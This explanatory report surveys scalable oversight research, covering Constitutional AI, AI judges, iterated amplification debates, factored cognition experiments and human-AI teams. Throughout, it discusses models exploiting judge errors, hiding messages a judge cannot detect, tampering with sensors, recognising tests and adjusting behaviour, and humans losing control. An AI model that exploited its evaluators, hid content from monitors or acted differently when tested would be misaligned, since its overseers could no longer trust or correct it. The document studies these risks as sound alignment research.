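In the first stage, the helpful model answered about 183,000 requests designed to provoke harmful replies, such as one for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The researchers then had it criticise each answer under one of the principles, chosen at random, and write a better version. The model did this four times for each request. The researchers then trained a pretrained model on the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

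The second stage resembled RLHF, except that an AI judge made the comparisons about harm. The judge chose between two answers using a randomly selected principle. One principle was to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on these choices and used its scores as rewards for the assistant.

Paid raters found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained with human labels for harm. The comparison was not entirely even, because these raters had instructions to prefer answers that explained a refusal over ones that dodged the question, whereas the people who gave the older labels had probably favored dodging. Too much training also made the assistant preachy, and it added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to many of its replies.

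### From a verdict to a reward

Bai and colleagues trained the reward model on the judge's probabilities rather than just its choice of answer. If the judge gives the reply "A" a probability of 60% and "B" 20%, these are rescaled to 75% and 25%. The reward model then learns to score A about 1.1 points higher than B, since 1 / (1 + e^(−1.1)) is about 75%. When the judge reasoned in writing first, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, which led the assistant to give more extreme answers. Bai and colleagues therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which limits the lead to about 0.4 points.

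Developers can also use an AI judge's verdicts as the reward, without training a separate reward model. Kenton and colleagues asked a judge eight times whether a solution was correct and used the share of favourable verdicts as the reward, so six favourable verdicts gave a reward of 0.75.

In Constitutional AI, people no longer labelled any answers as harmful. They still wrote the principles and a few worked examples for the judge, wrote 42,496 of the requests meant to provoke harmful answers, and made 135,296 comparisons of which answer was more helpful. Bai and colleagues chose the principles fairly informally for research, and thought a wider group of people should rewrite them before real use.

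In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, people supplied the problems and the judge's instructions but gave no verdicts during training. Kenton and colleagues think this kind of training could become the dominant method for tasks without known answers, with each generation of models judging the next. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note that developers already rely on expert labels, AI ratings or both in areas such as creative writing and the design of experiments. Attempts to make AI ratings more reliable often still rely on experts to write scoring guides and select data.

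### Shared blind spots

An AI judge may overlook the same flaws as the model it scores, especially if both learned from similar data. Suppose the model and the judge each miss 10% of the flaws in the model's answers. Both miss only 1% of the flaws if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss the same ones, and training does not penalize those flaws. A model in training may also learn to exploit the judge's errors, as happened in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues.

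Earlier research cited by Elasky and colleagues found that AI judges tend to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and answers they wrote themselves. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Superalignment Should Advance Now*, add that when models learn repeatedly from AI feedback, errors can build up and answers can become less varied. They believe a model can close a moderate gap in ability without correct labels, much as a student who can add can learn to multiply. But they expect feedback from equally capable models only to bring out abilities a model already has.

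Developers can try to make the judge's errors less uniform. Bai and colleagues found that choosing at random among 16 principles produced more reliable scores than using one principle throughout. Varying the principle helps when one is badly worded, but it can't supply knowledge the judge lacks. Adding another model helps only if that model detects more than the judge does. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of an AI judge with an AI critic. The verdicts did not improve in two of the pairings, and in both of those the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

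Bai and colleagues set two conditions for using AI supervision on more capable systems. The supervisor's abilities have to keep pace with the model it supervises, and the supervisor has to stay aligned with what people intend.

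## The case that these loops do not keep a model aligned

Every loop needs helpers that stay aligned from one round to the next. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky (2018) argues that iterated amplification gives no good reason to expect this. In replies printed beside the objections, Christiano agreed that all of the difficulties were legitimate, but the two disagree about how hard they are to overcome. Yudkowsky thinks the method would work only for someone who already had an aligned superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person.

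### Good workers in a system that none of them understands

People can apply their good intentions only to things they understand. Yudkowsky explains this with the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A person who speaks only English sits in a room and follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols. The room gives sensible answers in Chinese, though the person inside understands none of them. Searle concluded that the room doesn't understand Chinese either. Yudkowsky thinks the room can understand Chinese even if the person doesn't, and that the whole may therefore differ from its parts in other ways too. For example, if the room orders dinner in Chinese, the person inside doesn't choose the dish, because they don't understand the order.

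Christiano described an amplified system as people who each live for one day and pass messages to one another, with no one seeing the whole. Suppose such people design a transit system. One adds up construction costs and another compares two bus routes. They could all be honest and kind without anyone noticing that the combined plan cuts off a neighbourhood.

Yudkowsky asks how workers who each have only one day could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks. The workers start the day knowing only arithmetic and are bright enough to understand algebra by the evening. The Hessian is the table of a function's second derivatives, which describe how its slope changes. For a network with a million adjustable numbers, the table has a trillion entries, and the method uses the information in it without writing it out. A layperson can picture a second derivative as acceleration,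 but Yudkowsky knows of no everyday picture that would explain this method well enough to design with it. He thinks the workers could succeed only by carrying out the tiny steps of a program that does the real thinking. Even if they were free to break the program's rules, they wouldn't know when to break them.

Christiano thinks misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures, such as a search for whatever wins the most approval. He doesn't claim that aligned parts always make an aligned whole. His plan is to build weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in ways that add capability without adding harmful optimisation, and repeat. For example, a team could try a huge number of ideas to replace one person's flash of insight. That search might turn up an idea that fools whoever evaluates it, so the evaluation has to be larger and more secure than the search.

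This reply depends on whether people can divide hard thinking into parts they still understand. One commenter on the exchange thought 100,000 scientists working in sequence for a week each might match one scientist working for a year, but expected them to become "human transistors" if they had only ten minutes each. Christiano predicted good demonstrations of divided work within one or two years. Two years later, he reported reasonable progress on easier questions, but much less than he had hoped for.

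Yudkowsky had also asked what narrower assumption could replace "aligned parts make an aligned whole". Christiano later answered, in *Towards formalizing universality*, that a large enough team has to be better informed than any simpler computation it oversees. If a model has learned something that affects whether its answer is good, the team must be able to work that out too.

Christiano now heads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where researchers try to predict a model's rare failures from its internal structure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of them, makes a point close to Yudkowsky's. A network can be deceptive even though no single neuron can, because deception arises from the way the network's components interact. Checking that each component is harmless is therefore not enough, because the components must also be unable to work together towards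 something harmful.

### Copies that are almost right

Yudkowsky finds one idea in the proposal valuable, namely that an exact imitation of a good person would be as good as that person. A model trained to win the person's approval might not be, because it could get that approval through reward hacking.

In practice, imitations of a person are inexact, and their safety depends on how they differ from the original. Yudkowsky would mostly trust a copy known to behave exactly like Christiano with five fewer IQ points. He would not trust a copy merely because people couldn't tell it from a human, since it might do any harm that people can't detect. Nobody knows how quickly safety declines between these two cases.

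Imitating a person closely also takes more ability than outperforming them. An AI that beats the Go master Shusaku is easier to build than one whose games a scholar would mistake for his. A learner that could copy people closely would therefore already be powerful before developers had any reason to trust it.

One early idea was to train a million varied predictors of human behaviour and test them against a real person wherever they disagreed. Yudkowsky estimated how much human time this would take. Suppose a hostile predictor moves one millionth of its probability from what the person would really write to harmful messages. Each test then lowers its odds against an honest predictor by about one part in a million. A million tests lower them by a factor of e, or about 2.7, and seven million by a factor of about 1,000. To allow for hostile predictors that get ahead by luck, he doubled the number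 of tests to 14 million. Each test takes a person a day, so all of them would take about 38,000 years of human thought.

Christiano believed that better mathematics could greatly reduce this number, but he had already become pessimistic about the approach for other reasons. He also agreed that exact imitation isn't realistic. He wants imperfect copies to fail through incompetence, not by pursuing their own aims. He hopes to make them corrigible, meaning they accept correction and help people stay in control. He thinks this is more like breeding an animal to be docile than breeding it to care about one complicated goal, so moderate errors in training might do little harm.

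### The Rubik's Cube program

Developers who want a model to write a program that solves a Rubik's Cube can run the program on thousands of scrambled cubes, count the moves and reward the model accordingly. If the program also manipulated the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals, it would still solve every cube and the model would receive the same reward. Yudkowsky calls this the "X-and-only-X" problem, where X is the task. It's much easier to verify that an output does X than that it does X and nothing else. He thinks this and similar problems could add two years to a careful team's work, while a less careful team trains on the easy check.

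Christiano's main answer is informed oversight, in which the judge is more capable than the model and can also see some of how the model reached its output. For example, the model could share part of its network with a second model that explains what the first is doing.

Making the judge more able than the model would not be enough to keep the model aligned. Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains that a judge's rewards teach the right behaviour only if its score for an output is as good an estimate of the output's true value as the model could make. Suppose a model fills in a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions, then hands over only some of the numbers. A smarter judge can solve the puzzle too, but most solutions won't match these numbers, so it can't easily tell whether they belong to any complete solution. It could tell if the model showed the rest.

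Hidden messages are harder to deal with. Suppose the judge wants pictures of cats without secret messages. If it can't tell which pictures have them, it has to give every picture the same score. Someone who knows of a message can reveal it, but a model that hid nothing has no short way to prove it. The same problem arises with the Rubik's Cube program.

Reading the model's reasoning could reveal a plan to deceive the judge. It would help less if the model had no such plan and training had reinforced a line of thought that happens to exploit a weakness in the judge.

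*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a related problem, in which a model predicts what cameras will show and a planner chooses actions that lead to good-looking pictures. Some of these actions tamper with the cameras. The prediction model may have learned enough to detect the tampering, but developers don't know how to train it to report what it has learned instead of what people would believe after seeing the pictures.

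### Rare failures

Even a perfect judge of the outputs in training could miss a failure that occurs only on rare inputs. Christiano's work on worst-case behaviour is about failures in which a model uses its intelligence for something harmful. Ordinary mistakes concern him less. He has considered several ways to prevent such failures:

- Adversarial training uses another model to search for inputs that cause a catastrophe, then trains on what it finds.
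- Verification tries to prove that no such input exists.
- Transparency research looks inside the model for the conditions under which it would fail.

Searching alone soon stops finding many new failures. If the Nth failure turns up after 2ᴺ seconds, a day of searching finds 16 failures and a year finds only 24. Verification requires a precise definition of catastrophe, which nobody has.

Christiano illustrates the value of transparency with aliens who breed humans to do mathematics. The humans solve every problem they receive, so they seem reliable from their behaviour. If the aliens could read the humans' thoughts, they might learn that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would stop at the first chance of escape. But if the aliens kept removing every human with such thoughts, they might be left with humans whose thoughts they couldn't interpret.

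In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes the standard he later adopted. He looks for training methods for which he can't think of any plausible way the model would end up strategically deceiving people and resisting correction. This is much stricter than requiring a method to work well on the models of the day.

### The argument from induction

Informed oversight needs a judge that is more capable than the model, and Christiano's loop is supposed to provide one in every round by having a person work with copies of the last aligned model. As in recursive reward modelling, each aligned model then makes it possible to train a slightly stronger aligned successor. In a 2017 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano explained that before anyone tries to build an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, they can build one with an IQ of 199. Developers then only have to preserve alignment through each small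 increase in capability, and never have to create it in a system far more capable than they are.

Shorter steps help much only if the risk per step falls faster than the step's length. Suppose that reaching some level of ability takes ten steps, each with a 4% chance of losing alignment. The model stays aligned through all ten about 66% of the time. With twenty steps half as long, each with a 2% risk, that chance is still only about 67%. It rises to 82% if halving the length cuts the risk per step to 1%.

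Yudkowsky objects to the starting point, a learner that imitates people. He thinks a learner that could imitate even people with an IQ of 90 for a day, closely enough that the copies stayed well-meaning inside a vast bureaucracy, would already be powerful enough to get harmful outputs past its developers. If the developers had a way to make that learner trustworthy, he argues, they could use it to align a powerful AI directly and would not need amplification. He compares training to natural selection, which favoured whatever spread people's genes but produced people with hundreds of other goals.

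Christiano replied that nobody was steering natural selection to prevent this, but developers can train a model in situations where the intended goal and other likely goals lead to different actions, or where nobody seems to be watching. He also said that the first round could use an AI similar to those of 2017, well below human ability, so anyone who thought it would fail should be able to say what such systems could not do.

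A loop can also stop improving. Yudkowsky imagines a network that chooses better Go moves the longer it runs, but only up to a point. Developers could train a second network to start at the level the first reaches after a long run. Once extra running time stopped helping, they would gain nothing by repeating the process, because the network would have no final score to learn from. Christiano accepts that amplification can do no better than a person with unlimited time to think, but he expects that to be good enough.

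### Armstrong's criticisms

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, questions the idea of "preserving alignment". A spam filter is aligned as long as all it can do is sort messages, but that is little evidence of how it would behave if it controlled a company. Even if a model and its successor are both aligned on one set of tasks and available actions, the loop will give the successor harder tasks and more powerful actions. Whether it is aligned on those is a separate question, which developers have to answer again in every round.

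Helpers with narrow tasks may also lack the context to recognise harm. Cutting a person open is wrong for almost anyone but a surgeon. A helper driving someone to a meeting needs to know whether the pigeon in the road is common or the last male of its species. Giving every helper the full context would defeat the purpose of dividing the work.

The person at the top depends on the helpers' summaries and predictions. Armstrong points out that helpers can steer a person using only true statements, and that a shared bias is enough to cause this even if they don't conspire. People's values are also incomplete and contradictory, so almost any summary will influence how the person resolves the contradictions.

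He also describes how an innocent habit could produce manipulative helpers. A person asks several copies of the model for a plan and stops as soon as one offers a plan that looks good. Distillation trains the next model to produce acceptable plans quickly. After a few rounds the helpers may be very good at getting plans accepted, and the person would have only those helpers to investigate with.

Supporters answer that corrigible helpers would try to keep the person in control. Armstrong doubts that developers can make corrigibility work and notes that it wouldn't resolve contradictions in the person's values. He suspects that anyone who could solve all these problems would no longer need the loop. He is more hopeful about a limited version that would run for a few rounds and use the improved abilities to work on alignment.

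### How language models changed the dispute

Pretraining has made part of Yudkowsky's objection to the starting point out of date. By training on human text, developers obtained models that imitate people well on most subjects, without first needing a superintelligence or millions of days of specially recorded human thought. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned", though he remains very worried about later ones. Some supporters of the induction argument say such a model is the aligned starting point the argument needs.

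The argument from imitation is less relevant now that laboratories go on to train these models with reinforcement learning, using scores from reward models, AI judges or automatic checks. Yudkowsky liked exact imitation because it would have avoided this kind of training. A model that is rewarded when its code passes tests is in the same position as the one that wrote the Rubik's Cube program.

Experiments can test other parts of the dispute. Researchers can watch people try to divide hard problems, an approach John Wentworth, a researcher, thinks will usually fail. They have begun to measure how well oversight works as a model becomes more capable than its judge. They can also train imperfect copies of a well-behaved model and check whether the copies behave harmfully.

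It's much harder to test whether a model does its task and nothing else, because the model may recognise the test. In a November lecture, Christiano said that AI systems can become aware of being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

Christiano has long shared much of Yudkowsky's concern, and in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* he agrees that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. In an August 2026 debate with Geoffrey Irving, Yudkowsky said that aligning superhuman AI is beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving, one of the inventors of AI debate, signalled strong disagreement, according to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026).

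The induction argument depends on checking each model before it helps train the next, and fast progress now leaves less time for those checks. In his November interview with Patel, Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He expects better judges to help for the next few generations of models. But if progress then accelerates rapidly towards superintelligence, he thinks people will quite likely lose control of the systems along the way.

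## Can hard problems be split into parts that people can judge?

Iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate all assume that hard thinking can be split into parts that people can handle, which researchers call the factored cognition hypothesis. Ought (2018), a research organisation that spent several years testing the hypothesis with human participants, asked whether the parts could be given to workers "who don't know the big picture".

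### What the hypothesis claims

For a given problem, the hypothesis is that some division of the work exists with three properties:

- no single worker does a large share of the thinking
- a person can check each piece without knowing the rest
- the pieces combine into a right answer.

Without the first property, the hypothesis would be trivial. If one member of a group of 100 people can solve a problem, the group can solve it by leaving the whole job to that member.

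Splitting clearly helps with some problems, such as running an assembly line or designing a car that no employee could design alone. The training loops depend on a much stronger claim, that people can divide the whole of a hard problem this way, including every part of every part. If a project contains 100 subproblems and each independently has a 99% chance of dividing well, the chance that all of them do is only about 37%. A gain of a few per cent is enough for one round of iterated amplification, but the next round requires another gain on harder questions.

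### Summarising whole books

In the largest test with real human judgements, OpenAI trained GPT-3 to summarise novels averaging more than 100,000 words (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*). The model could take in only 2,048 tokens (about 1,500 words) at a time, so a fixed program cut each book into chunks.

The chunks form the bottom of a tree. At height 0, the model summarises the book's own text. At height 1, it receives a series of those summaries, typically 10 to 13, and summarises them. This continues until one summary covers the book. Each step shortens the text by a factor of 5 to 10. At a factor of 10, a book of 100,000 words shrinks to 10,000 words, then 1,000, then 100. The model also receives earlier summaries from the same level, which cover the story so far.

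People supplied training data one node at a time, first writing summaries for the model to imitate and then comparing pairs of the model's own summaries, as in ordinary RLHF. A labeller judging a summary at height 1 read only the height 0 summaries beneath it, not the chapters they came from. Without the split, a labeller would have had to read the entire book, which Wu and colleagues estimate would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

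For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, as some human summaries did, and more than 15% scored 5. On average, the model still scored far below people. Its summaries often read like lists of events, and whole-book summaries scored lower than the individual steps because mistakes from every level ended up in them.

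A model trained only on the first few chunks and the summary above them did about as well on whole books as one trained on the full tree, which is encouraging for amplification. But further training on the full tree did not help, and the last model trained that way was noticeably worse than the one before it.

Some of the mistakes came from splitting the text. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. In a mystery novel, a summary may leave out a clue that becomes important 200 pages later. Wu and colleagues also describe resentment that builds up through small details, each too minor for a chapter summary. The theme can then be missing from the whole tree of summaries, even if each one is a fair account of its input.

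Models can now take in a whole novel at once, so they no longer need to split it into parts to summarise it. Splitting may still make them more accurate. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5 did better with splitting on a test where almost every line of a long text mattered. But a novel takes a person as long to read as it did in 2021, and a labeller who hasn't read it still needs some way to judge the summary.

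### Ten minutes each

A book can be split by its pages. To find out whether people could work out for themselves how to split a problem, Ought had programmers solve mathematical puzzles in relay in late 2018, as Goldhaber and Evans describe in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. Each player worked on a problem for ten minutes, then left notes and code for a stranger who had seen none of the earlier work. A typical problem was to count the ways of writing 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers.

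The 103 players began 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, about 72 minutes per problem. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Some players used up their ten minutes reading a ten-page document. In the longest chain, 41 people worked on one problem, and none of them fixed a mistake that was confined to one line of code. One player recalled making the most progress when the task in the notes was self-contained, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

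Goldhaber and Evans don't conclude much from this. The players were new to the format, the turns were spread unevenly over the problems, and nobody ran a careful comparison with people working alone. The relay was also a chain in which everyone saw the whole problem, rather than a tree of separate questions. Some of the successes may not support the hypothesis either. A participant told John Wentworth, a researcher who doubts that most hard problems can be divided, that eventually one person would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn.

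### Judging one step of an argument

By 2019 Ought had stopped asking people to divide tasks and was asking them to divide the evaluation of answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons, including that interesting tasks needed extremely large trees of subtasks. In the new experiments, a judge decided which of two experts was honest about a music review. The experts had read the review, but the judge could read no more than 650 characters. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each question went to a new judge, who faced the same kind of choice between two answers.

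These trees also grew. Work on one lasted more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments shared among 22 people, but never answered the original question. Ought reported that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

Ought (2020) then tried much smaller arguments, using 49 claims about film reviews, roughly half of them false. An expert backed each claim with subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each participant saw one step of an argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. An argument passed only if every step passed.

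With the best settings for combining these estimates, the verdict was right for 69% of the claims, compared with 65% when the arguments had quotations but no subclaims. This difference is too small to show that adding subclaims helped. Ought also chose the settings after seeing the results, and two other settings gave 59% and 55%, not much better than guessing. Participants disagreed widely about the same step.

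Requiring every step to pass screens out false claims but also rejects many true ones. At the 69% setting, the method rejected 24 of the 25 false claims but accepted only 10 of the 24 true ones. Deeper trees cause more true claims to be rejected unless judges improve. If judges accept a sound step 90% of the time, an argument with four sound steps passes 66% of the time, and one with 20 passes 12%.

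Ought also looked at why false claims got through. Nine did under an intermediate setting, and in eight of those cases the judges failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. One false claim was that a film is about high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning it as an insult to adults. Hints that the characters were older were scattered across the review, so no short quotation could correct the impression.

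In its 2022 *AMA*, Ought said it had been hard to tell after a failure whether it had picked the wrong task or the method didn't work. Its findings seemed brittle and depended heavily on the task. By then, Ought had turned to building a research assistant that splits questions about scientific papers into parts.

### The argument from human organisations

Wentworth thinks such experiments only confirm what ordinary companies already show. In a deliberately one-sided 2022 essay, he argued that companies have every reason to divide intellectual work well but are bad at it, because coordinating people is difficult and expensive. For example, a business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows contract law, but Wentworth expects an owner who is also a lawyer to write a much better contract than an owner and a lawyer working together. He has seen the same with software, where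 a designer who can code does better than a designer working with a programmer.

An engineer who replied to him gave the reason. Ten people can design a better device than any one of them could alone, but only if they constantly explain things to one another until they all understand most of the project. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with the laser is a different algorithm, and nobody will find it if one person sees only the laser and another sees only the algorithm.

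Wentworth also worries that persuasive messages could spread up the tree whether or not they are true. Suppose a worker near the bottom ignores the question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, with a gripping argument attached. The worker above may pass it on. If one copy in 1,000 writes such a message, the tree of 88,573 copies described earlier will produce about 89 of them. At each level, people choose which messages to repeat, and the more persuasive ones survive. Even if every worker is honest, the person at the top may still receive the most persuasive message that any of them happened to produce.

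Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, objected that human organisations are the wrong comparison. Economists attribute most of the waste in firms and markets to people wanting different things. Employees, for example, exaggerate their own contributions and hide information from one another. Copies of one person share the same goals and have no reason to do this. Dai asked why the problems of real companies would remain if the copies' work were also free and unlimited. He was sceptical of such schemes for other reasons, but thought Wentworth was too confident in the argument from human organisations.

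Wentworth replied that a group must still work out which contributions were useful, and that this is hard even when nobody cheats. He had worked in start-ups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. Another commenter gave an example from a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates trusted each other but spent hours each week negotiating what was safe. They then agreed that anyone could take a risk by paying the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection, and most of the negotiating stopped. The housemates had been honest with each other, but they had lacked the information that the price gave them.

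Wentworth did accept that copies of a model have one advantage over people. Developers can train a model once in an elaborate way of dividing work and then copy it, whereas a firm has to teach its procedures to each new employee. He thought researchers should test this advantage on people first. He was also more hopeful about trees whose workers can run experiments, because experiments make a persuasive but false message less likely to survive.

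### Teams of AI agents

Copies of a model don't compete for pay or promotion, so teams of them offer a partial test of Dai's reply. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarises a study in which Cemri and colleagues analysed seven systems for running such teams, on more than 200 tasks. The teams often did little better than a single agent. They sometimes failed because agents made conflicting assumptions, or because one agent lacked context that another had. This supports Wentworth on the narrow point that shared goals don't remove coordination problems, though these agents had little training in working together.

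The benefit depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, all with the same tools and computing budget.

| Kind of task | Change in score compared with a single agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis, with a coordinator | 80.8% higher |
| Searching the web, with agents exchanging findings directly | 9.2% higher |
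| Planning in a game, where each step constrains the next | 39% to 70% lower, depending on the team |

A financial question may break into separate questions about revenue, costs and competitors. A plan is harder to divide because every agent needs to know what the others have decided. Teams of agents also tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. By the researchers' measure, agents working independently amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a coordinator checked their work before combining it.

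*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) proposes that splitting a task among agents helps when a single agent would lose more accuracy to the length of the text than a team would lose by handing work over. Agents make more mistakes as the text in front of them grows, and splitting avoids some of these, but agents also lose information when they hand work to one another. If an agent loses 12 points of accuracy by reading 200 pages at once, and a team loses 5 by handing over summaries, the team should do better. On 20 pages, the agent might lose only 2 points, and the team would do worse.

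Other recent work casts doubt on teams in general. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) argues that when software designs the team, the agents mostly duplicate each other's work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cites an experiment in which single agents and teams could write the same amount, and the single agents matched or beat several kinds of team on multi-step reasoning questions. The paper also says that copies of one model given different job titles tend to make the same mistakes.

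Giving the team and the single copy equal computation is a fair test for a company choosing a product, but it is stricter than amplification requires. For amplification, the team only has to do better than one copy. Developers can give it ten times as much computation, because they then train the next model to give the team's answer directly. They would still have to show that the extra computation helps more in a team than in a single agent that thinks for longer.

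Dividing a problem into very small parts can work when the steps are known. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) gave each agent a single move in the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, and used voting to correct errors. The puzzle has a known rule for the next move, as the permutation problem did in the first amplification experiments, so nobody had to discover how to divide it.

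### Whether people can check the pieces

Most of these agent experiments scored final answers against an answer key. But a team of agents can reach the right answer through parts that no person could judge, and the training loops depend on people judging the parts.

Dividing a question sometimes makes it easy to check. Ought's research assistant could split the question of whether a study was double-blind into smaller ones, ending with whether one paragraph mentions a placebo. A person can answer that in seconds by reading the paragraph. Similarly, someone who doubts a statement in a book summary can trace it down the tree of summaries to the original page.

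It's much harder to check for something that is missing. A theme that every chapter summary left out doesn't appear in the tree, so judges have nothing to follow. The false claims about film reviews got through mainly because judges overlooked missing evidence. Splitting a problem can also leave out the question that matters. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that delegating subtasks helped people with reading and knowledge questions but not with detecting deception.

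Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that part of a hard question can still be difficult to judge. For example, developers will have to answer whether a new model is secretly pursuing aims of its own. Part of that question is how much a particular experiment on a different model reveals about the new one, and experts disagree about such things. Bowkis and colleagues think dividing a question is useful if every part is easier to judge than the whole, but they say it is not known how often this is true in alignment research.

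The other problem is combining the judgements on the parts. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, all ten will clear it about once in ten million cases. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 5% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that makes every study clear the model, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5%. A person who checks the studies one by one could find each of them sound and still be far too confident that the model is safe. According to Bowkis and colleagues, no existing protocol handles such shared uncertainty satisfactorily.

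### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers need hard problems with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks like those used in sandwiching, or finished research projects too recent for the model to have learned their results. Sceptics such as Wentworth should help choose the problems, since it's easy to find some that divide well.

The workers would need weeks of practice with one way of dividing problems, which the relay players never had. Each would see only one piece of the problem, and some would try to slip in persuasive falsehoods. The researchers would fix the rules for combining answers in advance and try trees of one to five levels. They would compare the results with those of one person who has the same model's help and as many hours as all the workers combined. They would also record how much of the work the busiest worker did.

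If accuracy rose with each level towards that of the experts, while the busiest worker's share kept shrinking, the strong claim would have good support for that kind of problem. If accuracy levelled off early, the workers might have divided the problems badly. To check, the researchers could give the experts the correct answers, ask them to design the best division, and have new workers carry it out. The hypothesis is only that a good division exists. If experts who already know the answers can't produce one, more practice is unlikely to help.

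## What do people add when the AI is the better judge?

Even when a problem can be divided well, someone has to judge the pieces, and an AI already judges many kinds of work more accurately than a typical person. People can still improve the training signal if they catch enough of the AI's mistakes. When people and AI together are more accurate than either alone, researchers call this complementarity.

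Complementarity requires that people and the AI make different mistakes, and that there is some way to tell whose judgement to trust on each item. Suppose an AI correctly judges 90 of 100 answers as right or wrong. A person judges 75 correctly, including 6 of the 10 that the AI gets wrong. If the pair always knew whom to trust, they would score 96. If they tossed a coin whenever they disagreed, they would score about 83, well below the AI's 90.

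### Better than people, worse than the AI

In the early sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, participants who could chat with the model did substantially better than the model alone and better than they did without it. They did so on both the timed questions about long stories and MMLU, a test of knowledge in many academic and professional subjects.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did better than people alone where people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone where the AI was better.

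The same researchers have since had AI agents collect and analyse newer experiments, all of which used generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But only 171 of the comparisons included the AI working alone, and in those, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone.

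AI help improved people's performance most where the AI was stronger than they were. This is compatible with the earlier review because the two findings use different baselines. If a person scores 60 alone, the AI scores 90 alone and the pair scores 80, the pair does 20 points better than the person but 10 points worse than the AI. Developers could train on the AI's verdicts alone, so they need the pair to score above 90.

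People and AI did better together when they divided the work. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other differences between the experiments might explain this.

### Giving people the doubtful cases

Hybridisation divides the work between people and the AI item by item. The fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues is one of the few in which combining human judgement with that of a more accurate AI beat the AI alone on a realistic task. The AI judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with an average of 75.1% for individual participants and 80.6% for the majority vote of several participants.

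The AI was much less reliable on the 280 sentences where its repeated ratings agreed least. It was right on 60.5% of these, while the participants' majority vote was right on 71.3%.

| Sentences | Right if the AI judges all of them | Right if people judge the doubtful ones |
|---|---|---|
| 280 doubtful ones | 169 | 200 |
| 1,638 others | 1,513 | 1,513 |
| All 1,918 | 1,682 (87.7%) | 1,713 (89.3%) |

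The gain equals the share of items that people judge multiplied by their lead over the AI on those items. Here that is 14.6% × 10.8 points, or about 1.6 points. People could not have added much by judging the other sentences too, because the AI was right on about 92% of them.

Two details of the experiment favour the combination or the AI. Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off for "doubtful" using the same sentences on which they measured the result, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. The correct answers came from the majority vote of three raters specially trained in fact-checking. The AI beat ordinary online participants, but the experiment didn't compare it with individual trained raters.

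### Why showing the AI's verdict backfired

Jain and colleagues next tested whether the AI could help people judge the doubtful sentences, even though it was worse at this than people were. They compared nine forms of help with no help, each with a separate group of participants. Some groups saw only the AI's search results or the quotations it selected from web pages. Others also saw its reasoning, its verdict or its confidence.

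Only one form of help significantly raised overall accuracy: search results with quotations, but no reasoning or verdict.

| What participants saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

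(These are averages for individual participants. The figure of 45% follows from the other figures.)

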